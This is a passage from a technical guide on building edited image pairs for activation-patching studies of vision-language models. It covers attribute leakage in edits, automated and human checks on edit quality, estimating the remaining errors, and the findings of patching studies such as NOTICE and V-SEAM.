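In Nebioglu's study, a simple classifier could separate inpainted images from photographs using only the frequency spectrum of the background. A researcher could train a similar classifier to separate the green edits from the red controls using only the spectrum of the car. If it succeeds, the traces may depend on the colour, though the classifier could also be relying on highlights, which stand out to different degrees on dark and light paint.

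## Edits that change other attributes too

Suppose a researcher wants to find where a VLM represents a person's gender. The source image shows a smiling woman of about 30 in a blue cardigan, and the researcher uses an editing model to turn her into a man. The man in the edited image wears a suit, looks 40 and doesn't smile. This is attribute leakage, in which an edit unintentionally changes another meaningful attribute along with the target. Paste-back can't correct changes inside the mask, and a control edit that keeps the cardigan and the smile won't reproduce those changes. If a patch restores the answer "woman", the copied states may have carried information about her clothes, age or expression.

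### Entailed and accidental changes

Some edits require other attributes to change. A car that becomes a bus has to grow, and a road that becomes wet has to reflect the cars on it. Other changes are accidental. If an edit that turns a woman into a man also replaces her blue cardigan with a suit, the clothing changed only because the generator associates suits with men, who can wear blue cardigans too. A useful test is whether a photographer could take a picture in which the target attribute differs and the other attribute stays the same. If so, the extra change is accidental.

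Ageing is a less clear-cut case, which Pan and Bareinboim (2024) use in *Counterfactual Image Editing* to separate causes from correlations. Age turns hair grey, so an edit that makes a woman older should often give her grey hair. Age has no effect on gender, but most of the older people in their example dataset are men. An editor that has learned only which features occur together may therefore turn the older woman into a man, or leave her hair dark. Under the photographer's test, grey hair counts as an accidental change because some 70-year-olds have dark hair, even though ageing causes hair to go grey.

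### Why editors make accidental changes

Photographs contain many such correlations. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) measured how much the rest of a picture reveals about a person's gender. They trained one classifier on a list of the objects in each photograph and another on photographs with the person blacked out. Across four collections, the classifier using object lists was right in 70.6 to 81.3 per cent of cases and the one using backgrounds in 58.3 to 66.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A generator trained on similar pictures could learn the same associations, although the study used benchmark photographs rather than a generator's training data.

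The text encoder can also cause a word to affect the wrong object. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* (Mun, Nam et al., 2024) traces this to CLIP's text encoder, which pads a prompt to a fixed length with end markers and reads it from left to right. For "a red diamond and a golden apple", the markers' vectors mix all four ideas and can affect every part of the image. Even when the program confined each object's words to its own region, the apple had diamond-like decoration. Replacing the markers' vectors with zeros badly damaged the image. Editors that read the instruction with a VLM, such as Qwen-Image-Edit, may not have this fault.

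Strong guidance makes accidental changes larger. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) studied generators that take a list of attributes instead of a sentence. If the list changes from "female, young, smiling" to "male, young, smiling", a high guidance scale strengthens all three entries, so the man may smile more broadly than the woman did. With a prompt such as "a female CEO", a high scale could likewise push the clothes, pose and office towards a stereotype.

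Editors also tend to shift unusual features towards more typical ones. The many failed leg-count edits in Wang's study are consistent with this, and an audit of portrait editors found signs of a similar shift in skin colour.

### Leakage in pictures of people

The largest collection of such pairs is *SocialCounterfactuals*, which Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) made with Prompt-to-Prompt. Each set shows one occupation with different combinations of two attributes, for example a doctor across six races and two genders. As in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, they generated 100 candidates per set and filtered them with CLIP, but they also required the images in a set to resemble one another. They then removed sets in which CLIP couldn't detect the intended attributes in enough of the images. This left 170,832 of the 5.4 million images, about 3 per cent.

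In a manual check of 100 sets that varied race and gender, 90.8 per cent of the images matched their captions before the last filter and 97.5 per cent after it. If the remaining errors were independent, about a quarter of the twelve-image sets would still contain at least one wrong image. The check also covered only what the captions mention, so an image of a male doctor counts as correct even if he is older than the female doctor and dressed differently. The similarity filter gives one score for the whole picture, so it can't identify such changes.

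*PAIRS* is smaller, and Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) checked all of it by eye. They used Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to make 200 images, four for each of 50 scenes, showing a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. They accepted minor background differences that seemed irrelevant to a human viewer. They concede that a VLM might react to these, but argue that a model whose bias grows because of such small differences has a problem anyway. That is a fair defence for an audit of bias, but it doesn't help with patching, where the researcher has to know which difference the copied states carried.

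In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured some of these unwanted changes. They had Gemini 3 Pro Image change only the face in 48 photographs of people at work, producing ten combinations of race and gender per photograph. The average pixel difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. But this comparison can't detect unwanted changes of expression, because those also occur inside the face.

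They therefore had a VLM label each person as smiling, neutral or serious. In 12.1 per cent of the images, the expression differed from the most common one across versions of the same photograph. The true rate could be higher, because if editing removed the smile from all ten versions, none would count as changed. Excluding the images with differing expressions had little effect on their bias results. When VLMs chose which of two people they would rather approach for directions, each group's share of wins moved by about 7 percentage points on average, and the ranking of the groups stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.94).

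*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) audits portrait editors using instructions that mention neither race nor gender. It uses 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit each edited every portrait according to 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a CEO, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. Two VLMs scored the 5,040 results for changes in skin tone, race, gender and age.

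Depending on the editor, skin became lighter in 62 to 71 per cent of the images. The rate was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black people, and 44 per cent for White people. Apparent race changed in 14 per cent of the edits of Indian people and 1 per cent of the edits of White people. Seo and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to default to a White appearance. Some of the lightening may come from the whole picture becoming brighter, since many White people's skin also became lighter. A control edit would show how much of the lightening this explains.

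The VLM judges probably overestimated the effect too. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin, they gave the three editors averages of 3.46 to 3.64 on a sample of 500 images, while human raters gave averages of 3.18 to 3.22 on the same images. The human ratings also differed significantly between racial groups, so the evidence of unequal treatment doesn't come from the VLM judges alone.

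### Leakage between objects, colours and materials

Mun and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,000 editing tasks on 20 images that change the colour, material or identity of up to three objects at once. To measure leakage into the surroundings, they blank out the edited objects and use CLIP to score how well the rest of the picture matches the text of the edit. If turning a red pepper into a golden apple also turns a nearby green pepper gold, this score rises. A similar score compares each edited object with the text meant for another one. Lower scores are better on both measures, but even a perfect edit doesn't score zero.

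| Method | Leakage into surroundings | Leakage between edited objects | Background PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 21.5 | 17.3 | 11.2 dB |
| Free-Prompt-Editing | 21.1 | 17.4 | 12.8 dB |
| MasaCtrl | 20.2 | 16.7 | 15.0 dB |
| InfEdit | 19.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 dB |
| ALE | 16.0 | 15.3 | 30.0 dB |

ALE, their own method, encodes the text for each object separately, uses segmentation masks to confine each text to its object, and blends the source background back in at every step. In the example they show, blending alone protected the surroundings but let the two edited objects affect each other. Using separate texts and masks without blending kept the objects from affecting each other but let the surroundings change.

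The leakage scores are less useful for comparing colour with material. With ALE, colour edits preserved the background pixels best, with a PSNR of 33.0 dB against 30.6 for material edits and 29.0 for object swaps, but they also had the highest score for leakage into the surroundings, at 17.6 against 17.2 and 15.9. This is likely because "a pink-coloured wolf" still names the wolf, and a snowy forest matches that text better than it matches "an eagle", even if no pink has leaked.

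Neither score covers changes to another attribute of the same object. An editor could turn a matt red car glossy green, and neither score would detect the change in gloss. Some of the benchmark's own edits change both material and colour. For example, shoes "made of amber" turn orange, and a book "made of gold" turns yellow.

### Does one attribute include its consequences?

Whether the orange counts as leakage depends on what a researcher means by changing one attribute. Chen and colleagues edit only the face and keep everything else fixed, including the body and clothes. This suits a researcher who wants to know which visual cue a model uses, because clothes that stay the same can't explain a change in the model's answer.

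The drawback is that the result may be an unusual combination, such as a masculine face on a feminine-looking body. Chen and colleagues tested whether this mattered by comparing images in which the edited gender matched that of the person in the original photograph with images in which it didn't. The gap between the salaries VLMs estimated for men and women was 0.112 on the study's scale for matching images and 0.148 for the others, so the mismatch may have enlarged the gap but didn't create it. In a patching study, such combinations can cause a milder form of the problem with noise, because the model may process an unfamiliar input in an unusual way.

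Pan and Bareinboim argue that an edited image should show what the photograph would have looked like had the attribute been different, including any effects of that change. If an edit makes a woman older, her hair may also become greyer, but she must still be a woman. This approach suits a researcher who wants to predict how a model will treat older people as they actually appear.

The two approaches can give very different numbers. Suppose a model is asked "Is this person retired?", and adding wrinkles alone raises the logit difference by 2, while adding wrinkles and grey hair raises it by 5. The increase of 2 is the effect of an older face with the hair held fixed, and the increase of 5 is the effect of ageing together with one of its usual consequences. Both measurements are valid, but patching with the grey-haired pair can't show whether a component responds to the face or the hair.

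If an edit is allowed to change other attributes, someone also has to decide which changes to allow. Pan and Bareinboim prove that images and their labels don't determine what the correct edited image would be. Knowing which attributes affect which others isn't enough either. For example, knowing that age affects hair doesn't determine how grey a particular woman's hair would be. Their method therefore guarantees only that the features the user cares about behave consistently.

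For activation patching, it is usually better to hold other attributes fixed, because the aim is to connect a part of the model with one property. The researcher should then describe that property narrowly. People recognise gender partly by hairstyle and clothes, so a pair in which neither changes tests facial cues of gender rather than gender presentation as a whole. If an edit unavoidably changes another attribute, such as size when the new object is a bus, the researcher can include that attribute in the definition of the target.

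### Ways to reduce leakage

The simplest remedy is to name what must stay the same. Chen and colleagues' instruction lists the background, camera angle, posture, clothing, expression, approximate age and lighting, but lets hair and accessories change if the new face requires it. Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's skin tone, facial structure, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features. They report that this lowered FLUX.2-dev's racial change score by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people.

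The size of this improvement is doubtful. The reported reductions average 0.87 points over the seven groups, but FLUX.2-dev's average score without the description was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1. If the groups were equally large, that average could have fallen by at most 0.62 points. The reductions may come from a subset of images with unusually large changes.

Masking the face for editing and pasting the original pixels back everywhere else preserves the cardigan exactly. The edit can still change age or expression, because the face shows those as well as the target attribute.

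Xia and colleagues' remedy for excessive guidance is to set a separate scale for each group of attributes:

guided prediction = e0 + w_changed × (e_changed − e0) + w_fixed × (e_fixed − e0)

Here e0 is the prediction without any attributes, e_changed is the prediction with only the attributes that should change, and e_fixed is the prediction with only those that should stay. A high w_changed makes the person look more clearly male, while a moderate w_fixed avoids exaggerating the smile. The generator has to receive the attributes as separate inputs, so this method can't be applied directly to an editor that takes a written instruction.

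If some leakage remains, the researcher can make several edits that share only the target attribute. If the target is gender, one edited man might wear glasses, another might have a beard, and a third might have neither. A component that responds to beards should then respond in only one pair, while a component that responds to gender should respond in all three. The researcher has to vary the other attributes deliberately, because an editor that adds a suit every time will add one to all of these images.

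Balancing equalizes an attribute across the whole set of pairs. Suppose 30 of 100 women smile in the source images but only 10 of the 100 edited men do, and a smile raises the logit difference for "woman" by 3. If the effects are additive, the smiles contribute (0.30 − 0.10) × 3 = 0.6 to the average difference between the images. The researcher can remove this contribution by discarding or adding pairs until equal numbers of women and men smile. Like editing in both directions, this corrects the average but not the individual pairs.

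Balancing also becomes harder with each additional attribute. Smiles, glasses and suits alone give eight combinations, and Hirota and colleagues point out that colours and backgrounds are difficult to label comprehensively. Their classifier test can reveal remaining imbalances. A researcher would train a classifier to predict the target attribute from the other attributes alone, such as labels for clothing and expression, keeping both images of each pair in the same half of the data. Accuracy above 50 per cent on new pairs means that those attributes still differ systematically between the two images.

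Even small correlated details can affect the result. When Hirota and colleagues blacked out a random 10 per cent of the objects in photographs, the gender bias they measured in LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM, changed by 20.1 per cent on average. They recommend reporting such sensitivities next to the main result. For image pairs, the researcher can edit only the leaked attribute, for instance by removing the woman's smile, and report how much the logit difference changes.

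## Automated checks that only the intended change was made

A project that needs a thousand pairs may have to produce several thousand edits, too many to check by hand for a moved kerb, a missing road sign or a lost smile. Automated checks can do most of the sorting. They have to test separately whether the target attribute changed as requested and whether anything else changed.

A pair must pass both tests, so averaging the two scores is misleading. When Hong and colleagues averaged instruction following and visual consistency, Bagel-Think (61 out of 100) scored far higher than GPT-Image-1 (40), largely because Bagel-Think often left the image unchanged.

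### Counting changed pixels inside and outside the target

Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, describe a program that tests both conditions. It is part of a larger method, Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT), which checks whether a VLM's explanations fit what it sees. EDCT asks a VLM to explain an answer, edits a feature that the explanation cites, and asks again. If the VLM recognised a tennis racket by its strings, for example, an editor gives the racket a solid surface, and the new explanation should no longer mention strings. Before asking again, the program checks the edit. For the red car, it would work like this:

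1. A language model reads the instruction and extracts the type of edit ("modify") and the target object ("car").
2. The program chooses the image in which to look for the object. It uses the source image for modifications and removals, and the edited image for additions, because an added object exists only there.
3. A detector draws a box around the car, and SAM 2, a newer version of the segmentation model SAM, turns the box into an outline.
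4. The program widens the outline by a small margin to get the mask.
5. It aligns the edited image with the source, first by matching distinctive points with a method called ORB, then with optical flow.
6. It marks a pixel as changed if the colour and the strength of the edges there differ by more than a threshold, or if SSIM falls below a threshold.
7. It calculates the share of changed pixels inside the mask and the share outside it.
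8. The edit passes if more than 10 per cent of the pixels inside have changed and fewer than 30 per cent of those outside.

When an edit fails the checks, the program requests one more attempt, and about 20 per cent of these retries pass. If 300 of 1,000 edits failed at first, retrying would add about 60 to the 700 that passed. Each retry also creates another chance for a faulty edit to pass by mistake.

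The two thresholds are percentages of different areas, so they allow far more change outside the mask than they seem to. Take an image of a million pixels with a mask that covers 10 per cent of it. An edit can pass with just over 10,000 changed pixels inside the mask and just under 270,000 outside, which is 27 times as many. If f is the mask's share of the image, the limit is:

outside / inside = 0.3 × (1 − f) / (0.1 × f)

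For a mask covering 1 per cent of the image, it rises to 297. Even if every pixel in the larger mask changed, up to 2.7 times as many pixels could change outside it. The missing 256-pixel road sign from the earlier example would make up less than 0.1 per cent of the background, so this check could never catch it alone.

Such loose limits are defensible for EDCT, which studies answers and explanations that seldom depend on the road's texture, but they are much too loose for patching. A researcher can set a stricter limit by running the program on pairs that people have judged clean and choosing a threshold that nearly all of those pairs pass. Listing compact regions of change outside the mask, as well as their total area, would also catch the sign.

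The program measures how much of the car changed but not how, so it could pass a car that turned blue or one that stayed red but got new doors. Optical flow can also hide a displaced object by moving it back before the comparison, which is another reason to record the size of the shift.

### What the human validation shows

Ding and colleagues had two annotators judge whether 128 edits were valid. The program's verdict matched one annotator's on 115 edits (89.8 per cent) and the other's on 122 (95.3 per cent). The annotators agreed with each other on only 111 (86.7 per cent), so the program seems to judge validity as well as a person does.

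The agreement rates don't show how many faulty edits the program catches. One annotator accepted at least 100 of the 128 edits and the other at least 112, so a program that accepted everything would also agree with them most of the time. The published counts are even compatible with the program having accepted all 128 edits while one annotator rejected 13 and the other rejected 6. A better validation would include many edits known to be faulty and report how many of them the program rejected.

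The study also compares two editors, Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2 Max, but by their effect on EDCT's final score. This is the share of edits after which a VLM's answer and explanation both fit the edited image, here for Gemini-2.5-Flash:

| Language model that chose the features and judged the answers | Gemini 3 Pro Image | FLUX.2 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

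Switching the editor changed the score by 0.01, while switching the language model changed it by 0.06 to 0.08. This is reassuring for EDCT as a test of VLMs, but it doesn't show which editor makes cleaner edits, because the comparison omits how many of each editor's edits passed the check.

### The direction of the change in CLIP

Pixel counts can't distinguish a green car from a blue one, so a check also has to look at what the images show. One option is CLIP directional similarity, the score that Le and colleagues used to choose among their candidates. Written out in full, its cosine is:

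directional similarity = (ΔT · ΔI) / (|ΔT| × |ΔI|)

ΔT is the difference between the captions' CLIP vectors, and ΔI is the difference between the images' CLIP vectors. The dot product in the numerator multiplies the matching entries of ΔT and ΔI and adds up the results. Dividing by their lengths puts the score between −1 and 1.

Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show how the score behaves. Suppose the first entry measures how green the car is, the second stands for everything else, and ΔT is (1, 0).

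| Edited image | ΔI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Green car, street almost unchanged | (0.30, 0.10) | 0.95 |
| Red car with a faint green tint | (0.03, 0.01) | 0.95 |
| Green car, different street | (0.30, 0.40) | 0.60 |

The score falls when the street changes, but it can't distinguish a full repaint from a faint tint, because dividing by the lengths removes the size of the change. Le and colleagues therefore also required each image to match its own caption.

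Real captions don't isolate an attribute as neatly as (1, 0) does. The difference between CLIP's embeddings of "a woman" and "a man" may include clothes that often appear with men, so replacing a cardigan with a suit could raise the score. Hong and colleagues also warn that similarity scores such as CLIP's agree poorly with human judgement on fine details. Directional similarity is therefore more useful for ranking several versions of the green car than for deciding whether to accept a pair.

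### Asking questions about each image

A question can test one attribute at a time. The researcher gives a VLM each image separately and compares the answers:

| Question | Source image | Edited image |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the parked car? | red | green |
| How many cars are there? | one | one |
| Are the car's doors closed? | yes | yes |
| What is written on the shop sign? | any answer | the same answer |

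The questions in the last three rows test whether other features stayed the same. The researcher doesn't need to know the right answers, since the answers for the two images only have to match. For a portrait, the list should include whatever the editor is likely to change along with the target, such as age, expression and clothes.

A longer list of questions covers more attributes but rejects more good pairs. If the VLM gives matching answers to each question 97 per cent of the time when nothing has changed, and its errors are independent, a perfect pair has a 74 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰) of passing all ten questions. With twenty questions, the chance falls to 54 per cent. It is better to rephrase a failed question and ask it again, or have a person look at the pair, than to reject the pair after one mismatch.

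For *VisMin*, Awal and colleagues used a language model to write such questions from the caption and the edit instruction, and LLaVA 7B to answer them. For edits to objects and attributes, some questions covered only the edited region, while others covered the whole image to check the background. The filter also checked that the original caption no longer matched the edited image.

People then judged the remaining images in four steps, and an image advanced only if at least four of five annotators approved it. The study publishes acceptance rates instead of counts, so the last column of this table shows what those rates would do to 1,000 proposed edits, with one image made for each proposal that survives the first check:

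| Check | Accepted | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model: the proposed edit is minimal and plausible | 60% | 600 |
| VLM: the answers fit the edited image | 25% | 150 |
| People: the image looks natural and fits a sensible caption | 26% | 39 |
| People: the image shows the requested edit and no other change | 80% | 31 |
| People: the instruction changes only one aspect | 84% | 26 |
| People: the new caption makes only that change | 95% | 25 |

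The true numbers differ by type of edit because the language model's check applied only to objects and attributes, and images with altered counts or positions looked unnatural especially often. The finished benchmark has 2,084 samples: 579 for objects, 294 for attributes, 589 for counts and 622 for spatial relations.

The 26 per cent is weak evidence about the question filter, because the filter's questions tested content and not whether the image looked natural. The next row is more informative. Of the natural-looking images that had passed the filter, one in five still failed because too few annotators agreed that the requested edit was there and nothing else had changed. This matters for anyone who reuses *VisMin*'s training set, because its 64,392 samples went through the automatic filter but not the human checks. Awal and colleagues acknowledge that some contain distorted images or captions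 that don't match.

### Labelling what the edited image shows

The expected answers can be wrong too. If the instruction asks for a green car and the editor returns a turquoise one, an answer copied from the instruction doesn't match the image. For *ReactBench*, a benchmark that tests whether VLMs describe things that aren't there, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) had a model write the questions after the edits. The model received the images from before and after the edit, along with data about the scene, and people then verified the images and the answers.

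Minimal pairs need the same order of work, and the label must describe what is visible in the edited image. The instruction is only a record of what the researcher wanted. A car that turns out turquoise instead of the requested colour can still form a good colour pair if it is labelled "turquoise" and the question has a clear answer for both images. If the shop sign has also changed, relabelling can't fix the pair.

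### How often VLMs miss a change

All of these questions rely on a VLM to report what an image shows, but VLMs often report what they expect instead. Ding and colleagues tested six of them on 300 image-question pairs covering everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. Depending on the model and the number of edits, only 54 to 73 per cent of the answers were consistent with the edited image, compared with 44 to 62 per cent of the explanations. On EDCT's final score, which requires both to be consistent, Gemini-2.5-Flash did best with 0.60 and Gemma3-27B worst with 0.44. In a small additional experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B counted vehicle axles in 48 driving scenes with 69 per cent accuracy on the photographs and 34.5 per cent after the edits. If such a model checked the pairs, it would reject many good edits.

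Giving a VLM judge both images at once seems an obvious improvement. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested this with PriVE-Bench, a set of image pairs in which the altered image contradicts common knowledge, for instance by showing a bird with the wrong number of wings. Eight VLMs answered questions about the altered image alone, and then about both images with neutral labels. These are the models' average accuracies:

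| What was altered | Altered image only | Both images |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of an expected part | 52.8% | 35.4% |
| Number of parts or objects | 17.0% | 29.1% |
| Fashion logos and patterns | 29.5% | 39.4% |
| Features of common objects | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Contrast of a tumour in a brain scan | 34.6% | 42.4% |

Seven of the eight models improved modestly overall. GPT-5 rose from 46.7 to 54.5 per cent, while Gemma-3-12B fell by 8 points. Missing parts became harder to recognise when both images were shown, possibly because the normal image reinforced what the models expected.

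PriVE-Bench is deliberately hard because its prompts remind the model of what is normally true. A green car doesn't contradict any such expectation, so the benchmark's error rates don't predict how often a judge would misreport the car's colour. In another respect, the benchmark is easier than checking an edit, because each question directs the model to the altered feature, whereas a judge looking for unintended changes has to find them first.

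Zhou and colleagues included questions without such hints in a task where an editor had added, removed, moved or replaced an object in a crowded scene. Across questions with and without hints, Qwen3.5-27B was right 80 per cent of the time and InternVL2.5-8B 45 per cent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 3 to 14 percentage points for all nine Qwen and InternVL models that the study tested with and without it.

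For *MinCU*, Mu and colleagues required models to describe the one change in a pair, name the changed object and draw a box around it in each image. GPT 5.4 scored 20 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43. Many of these failures come from inaccurate boxes, so the models may have detected more changes than their scores reflect. A model with only two billion parameters reached 83 after training on about 8,000 such pairs. It might work well for checking that the intended edit was made, but every training pair had exactly one change, so it may miss a second one.

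### Making a VLM judge more reliable

Hong and colleagues compared judges with four human annotators, whose ratings agreed closely with one another. Gemini-3-Pro matched the human ratings better when it had enlarged crops or image tools as well as the full images than either it or GPT-4.1 did with the full images alone. When an editor turned the blue dustpan red, it also changed the dustpan's shape, but both judges without these aids called the edit flawless. In another example, the judges with tools found several errors in the background, while Gemini-3-Pro without them found one and GPT-4.1 found none.

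The most useful of these tools compares the two images pixel by pixel and returns matching crops from the places where they differ, so the judge doesn't have to search the whole image. Another tool sharpens the crops with a neural network. Because the network fills in plausible detail, the researcher should check that any difference also appears in the unsharpened crops.

Crops and enlarged views don't help every model. In tests by Sun, Tu and colleagues, an enlarged view of the altered area raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points and a crop raised GPT-5's by 4.5, but neither improved average accuracy across all eight models.

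The form of the judge's verdict also matters. For DLEBench, Hong's team replaced vague grades such as "most of the required changes are missing" with a list of specific failures, which the judge checks in order to determine the score. For patching, the list should also include changes in texture, lighting and position.

### Judges that share the studied model's blind spots

A judge related to the studied model may miss the same changes. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder, so if a change in the car's trim barely affects that encoder's output, a CLIP filter and a LLaVA judge may both miss it. Such a change can still affect a patching experiment, because a VLM's written answer reflects only part of what happens inside the model. The answer may not mention that the road looks different even though the visual tokens for the road have changed, and patching copies those tokens.

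Using a judge from another company reduces this risk but does not remove it. PriVE-Bench tested eight models from five developers on counting parts or objects in the altered images. The models gave the expected but wrong number in 53 to 94 per cent of their answers, depending on the model.

A second judge is much less useful if it misses the same faulty edits as the first. Suppose 30 per cent of edits are faulty, and a judge catches 80 per cent of these but wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the good ones. Of 1,000 edits, it accepts 630 good ones and 60 faulty ones, so 8.7 per cent of the accepted pairs are faulty. If a second judge has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, 567 good and 12 faulty pairs remain, and the rate drops to 2.1 per cent. If it misses exactly the same faulty edits, all 60 remain and the rate stays at about 9 per cent.

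### A combined procedure

The checks work best in an order that starts with cheap, repeatable measurements and uses the results to guide the judge:

1. Confirm that both images have the same dimensions and framing, and measure any shift between them. Reject the pair if the shift is too large.
2. Count the changed pixels inside and outside the mask, and list compact regions of change outside it. Do this before paste-back, which would make the outside identical.
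3. Paste back the source pixels if the design calls for it, then check that this hasn't cut off part of the edited object or left a seam.
4. Ask a VLM about the target attribute in each image separately.
5. Ask the preservation questions about each image and compare the answers.
6. Show both images to a judge from a different model family, with enlarged crops of the edited object and of every region listed in step 2. Ask it to name any failure.
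7. Write the label from the edited image.
8. Have a person inspect the accepted pairs, or a random sample if there are too many. Switching rapidly between the two images in the same place on the screen makes small differences easier to see.

Control edits should go through the same steps, except that the answer about the target must not change. The researcher should also keep the rejected pairs, record why each was rejected, and look at a sample to see whether the filter is mainly removing pairs that show crowded streets.

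Mu and colleagues had two people independently rate each pair as excellent, good, fair or poor, and kept only the pairs that both rated excellent.

### Estimating the remaining errors

Suppose 1,000 pairs pass the automated checks. A person inspects 200 of them, chosen at random, and finds 12 faulty ones. The estimated error rate is 12/200, or 6 per cent. The sample is small, so the researcher should report a range as well. The Wilson interval, which Ding and colleagues also use for their agreement rates, is:

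(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of inspected pairs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.06 and n = 200, the interval is 3.5 to 10.2 per cent. After removing the 12 faulty pairs, the researcher should expect about 48 more among the 800 uninspected pairs, with a plausible range of roughly 28 to 82.

If n inspected pairs contain no errors, the error rate across all pairs could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. This limit is about 3 per cent for 100 inspected pairs and 1 per cent for 300.

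Each type of edit needs its own sample, because an error rate measured on colour changes doesn't apply to changes in number. Each sample has to come from pairs that passed the final version of the filter, so a researcher who adjusts a threshold after seeing the errors needs to draw a new sample.

People make mistakes too, as the 17 disagreements between Ding's annotators suggest. The researcher can measure this by mixing pairs with known faults and pairs known to be clean into the inspection. If the reviewer flags a share s of the faulty pairs and a share f of the clean ones, the corrected error rate is:

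corrected rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

If a reviewer finds faults in 6 per cent of pairs, catches 80 per cent of the faults and never raises a false alarm, the corrected fault rate is 7.5 per cent. If the reviewer also flags 2 per cent of the clean pairs, the corrected rate is 5.1 per cent. The planted faults should resemble those that get past the filter, such as a slightly altered door handle, because a reviewer who spots every missing car may still miss half of the altered handles.

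## What patching studies with edited images have found

Once the pairs have passed their checks, the researcher must choose which internal states to copy. Studies using similar edited images have reached quite different conclusions about VLMs, and much of the disagreement comes from this choice.

### Retrieved and inpainted pairs in NOTICE

Golovanevsky and colleagues built their method, NOTICE, mainly on retrieved photographs, such as the puppy and the goat on grass, and tried inpainting as a side experiment. The photographs came from three collections. SVO-Probes labels each picture with a subject, a verb and an object. MIT-States shows objects in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings. The third contains small greyscale faces with different expressions. Each question offered two answers, for example "Is this person feeling happy or angry?"

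The patching experiments used BLIP and LLaVA-1.5, with 500 questions per collection that BLIP had answered correctly. BLIP got only 16 per cent of the SVO-Probes questions right, so the results for that collection cover a small and unusually easy share of its questions.

The tokens of two different photographs don't line up by position. NOTICE avoids this problem by copying hidden states at the words of the question, which occupy the same positions in both runs. At those positions, information from the image has already passed into the words, so the method can show which layers matter for this transfer, but not which part of the picture the information came from.

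The side experiment used the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2 to edit clean images from SVO-Probes. A contour mask marked the region to repaint, and the prompt was "a picture of" followed by the altered subject, verb and object. In one edit, a man sitting on sand became a man sitting on a chair. The guidance scale was 8 and the "DDIM value" was 120, presumably the number of denoising steps, since DDIM is a method for spacing those steps.

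Golovanevsky and colleagues then compared maps of BLIP's layers. With both retrieved and inpainted pairs, patching had a clear effect in the middle MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. With Gaussian noise, only the last MLP layers stood out. They showed the maps for retrieved and inpainted pairs side by side and called them highly similar, but didn't measure the similarity or say how many inpainted pairs they used.

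The maps may resemble each other because inpainting produces pairs as good as the retrieved ones, or because the maps are too coarse to reveal the flaws of either. The second explanation is plausible because retrieved pairs differ in far more than the target attribute, while inpainted pairs keep much of the original photograph. If such different pairs give the same map, the map probably isn't sensitive to the background, though a map of individual visual tokens could be.

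Alongside good generations, the study shows some that stray too far from the clean image, with examples for each type of change (subject, verb and object). It also notes that generated images can have faults such as extra fingers on a hand. Simple labels worked better; for example, "grass" gave more suitable images than "meadow". The study doesn't report how often the edits failed.

NOTICE's findings about attention heads are based on the retrieved pairs. Three heads in BLIP had large effects across all the tasks. One linked a word to the matching region of the image, one directed attention away from that region, and one reduced attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise received most of it. LLaVA-1.5 had six or seven such heads (the paper gives both numbers), and all of them only reduced attention to uninformative patches.

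In LLaVA, the effect of patching depended strongly on position. Copying a head's output at the answer word in the question changed the average logit difference by at most 0.016. At the word "Assistant:", which ends the prompt, some heads changed it by as much as 0.4.

Golovanevsky and colleagues defend loosely matched pairs by citing evidence that vision transformers recognise an object whatever surrounds it. They conclude that only the meaning of the images has to be controlled. But a model can recognise a puppy on two different lawns and still have different internal states for the two photographs.

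### Local edits in V-SEAM

Wang and colleagues wanted tighter control and developed V-SEAM, which edits only the region that the question asks about. For the red car, it would work like this:

1. GPT-4o, guided by hand-written examples, changes one element of the question, turning "Is the car red?" into "Is the car green?" People check the result. They rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the new questions, for reasons such as using "bright" as a colour.
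2. SAM outlines the car, starting from a box in the dataset's annotations or from a detector, and PowerPaint repaints the outlined region to fit the new question.
3. People inspect the edited image. They rejected about 10 per cent, either because the edit had failed or because something outside the region had changed.

The rejection rate is low compared with the 75 per cent that Awal and colleagues discarded through automatic filtering alone. V-SEAM's edits may have been easier, or its inspectors more lenient. The paper doesn't give the inspectors' criteria beyond the two reasons for rejection.

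Wang and colleagues sampled 12,647 yes/no questions from GQA, a large collection of questions about photographs. Of these, 2,800 were about colour or material, 4,902 about whether an object is present, and 4,945 about actions or positions. The researchers patched LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, but only on pairs where the model answered correctly before the edit and differently after it. This selection can introduce bias (see the next section).

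One paper criticises NOTICE's generated images for changing the background or the main object as well as the intended attribute. To support its own approach, it reports the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the source and altered images.

| Change to the image | Colour | Indoor objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-SEAM's local edit | 0.917 | 0.897 | 0.854 |
| Redrawing the whole image with Stable Diffusion | 0.689 | 0.621 | 0.559 |
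| Masking a region | 0.601 | 0.682 | 0.421 |
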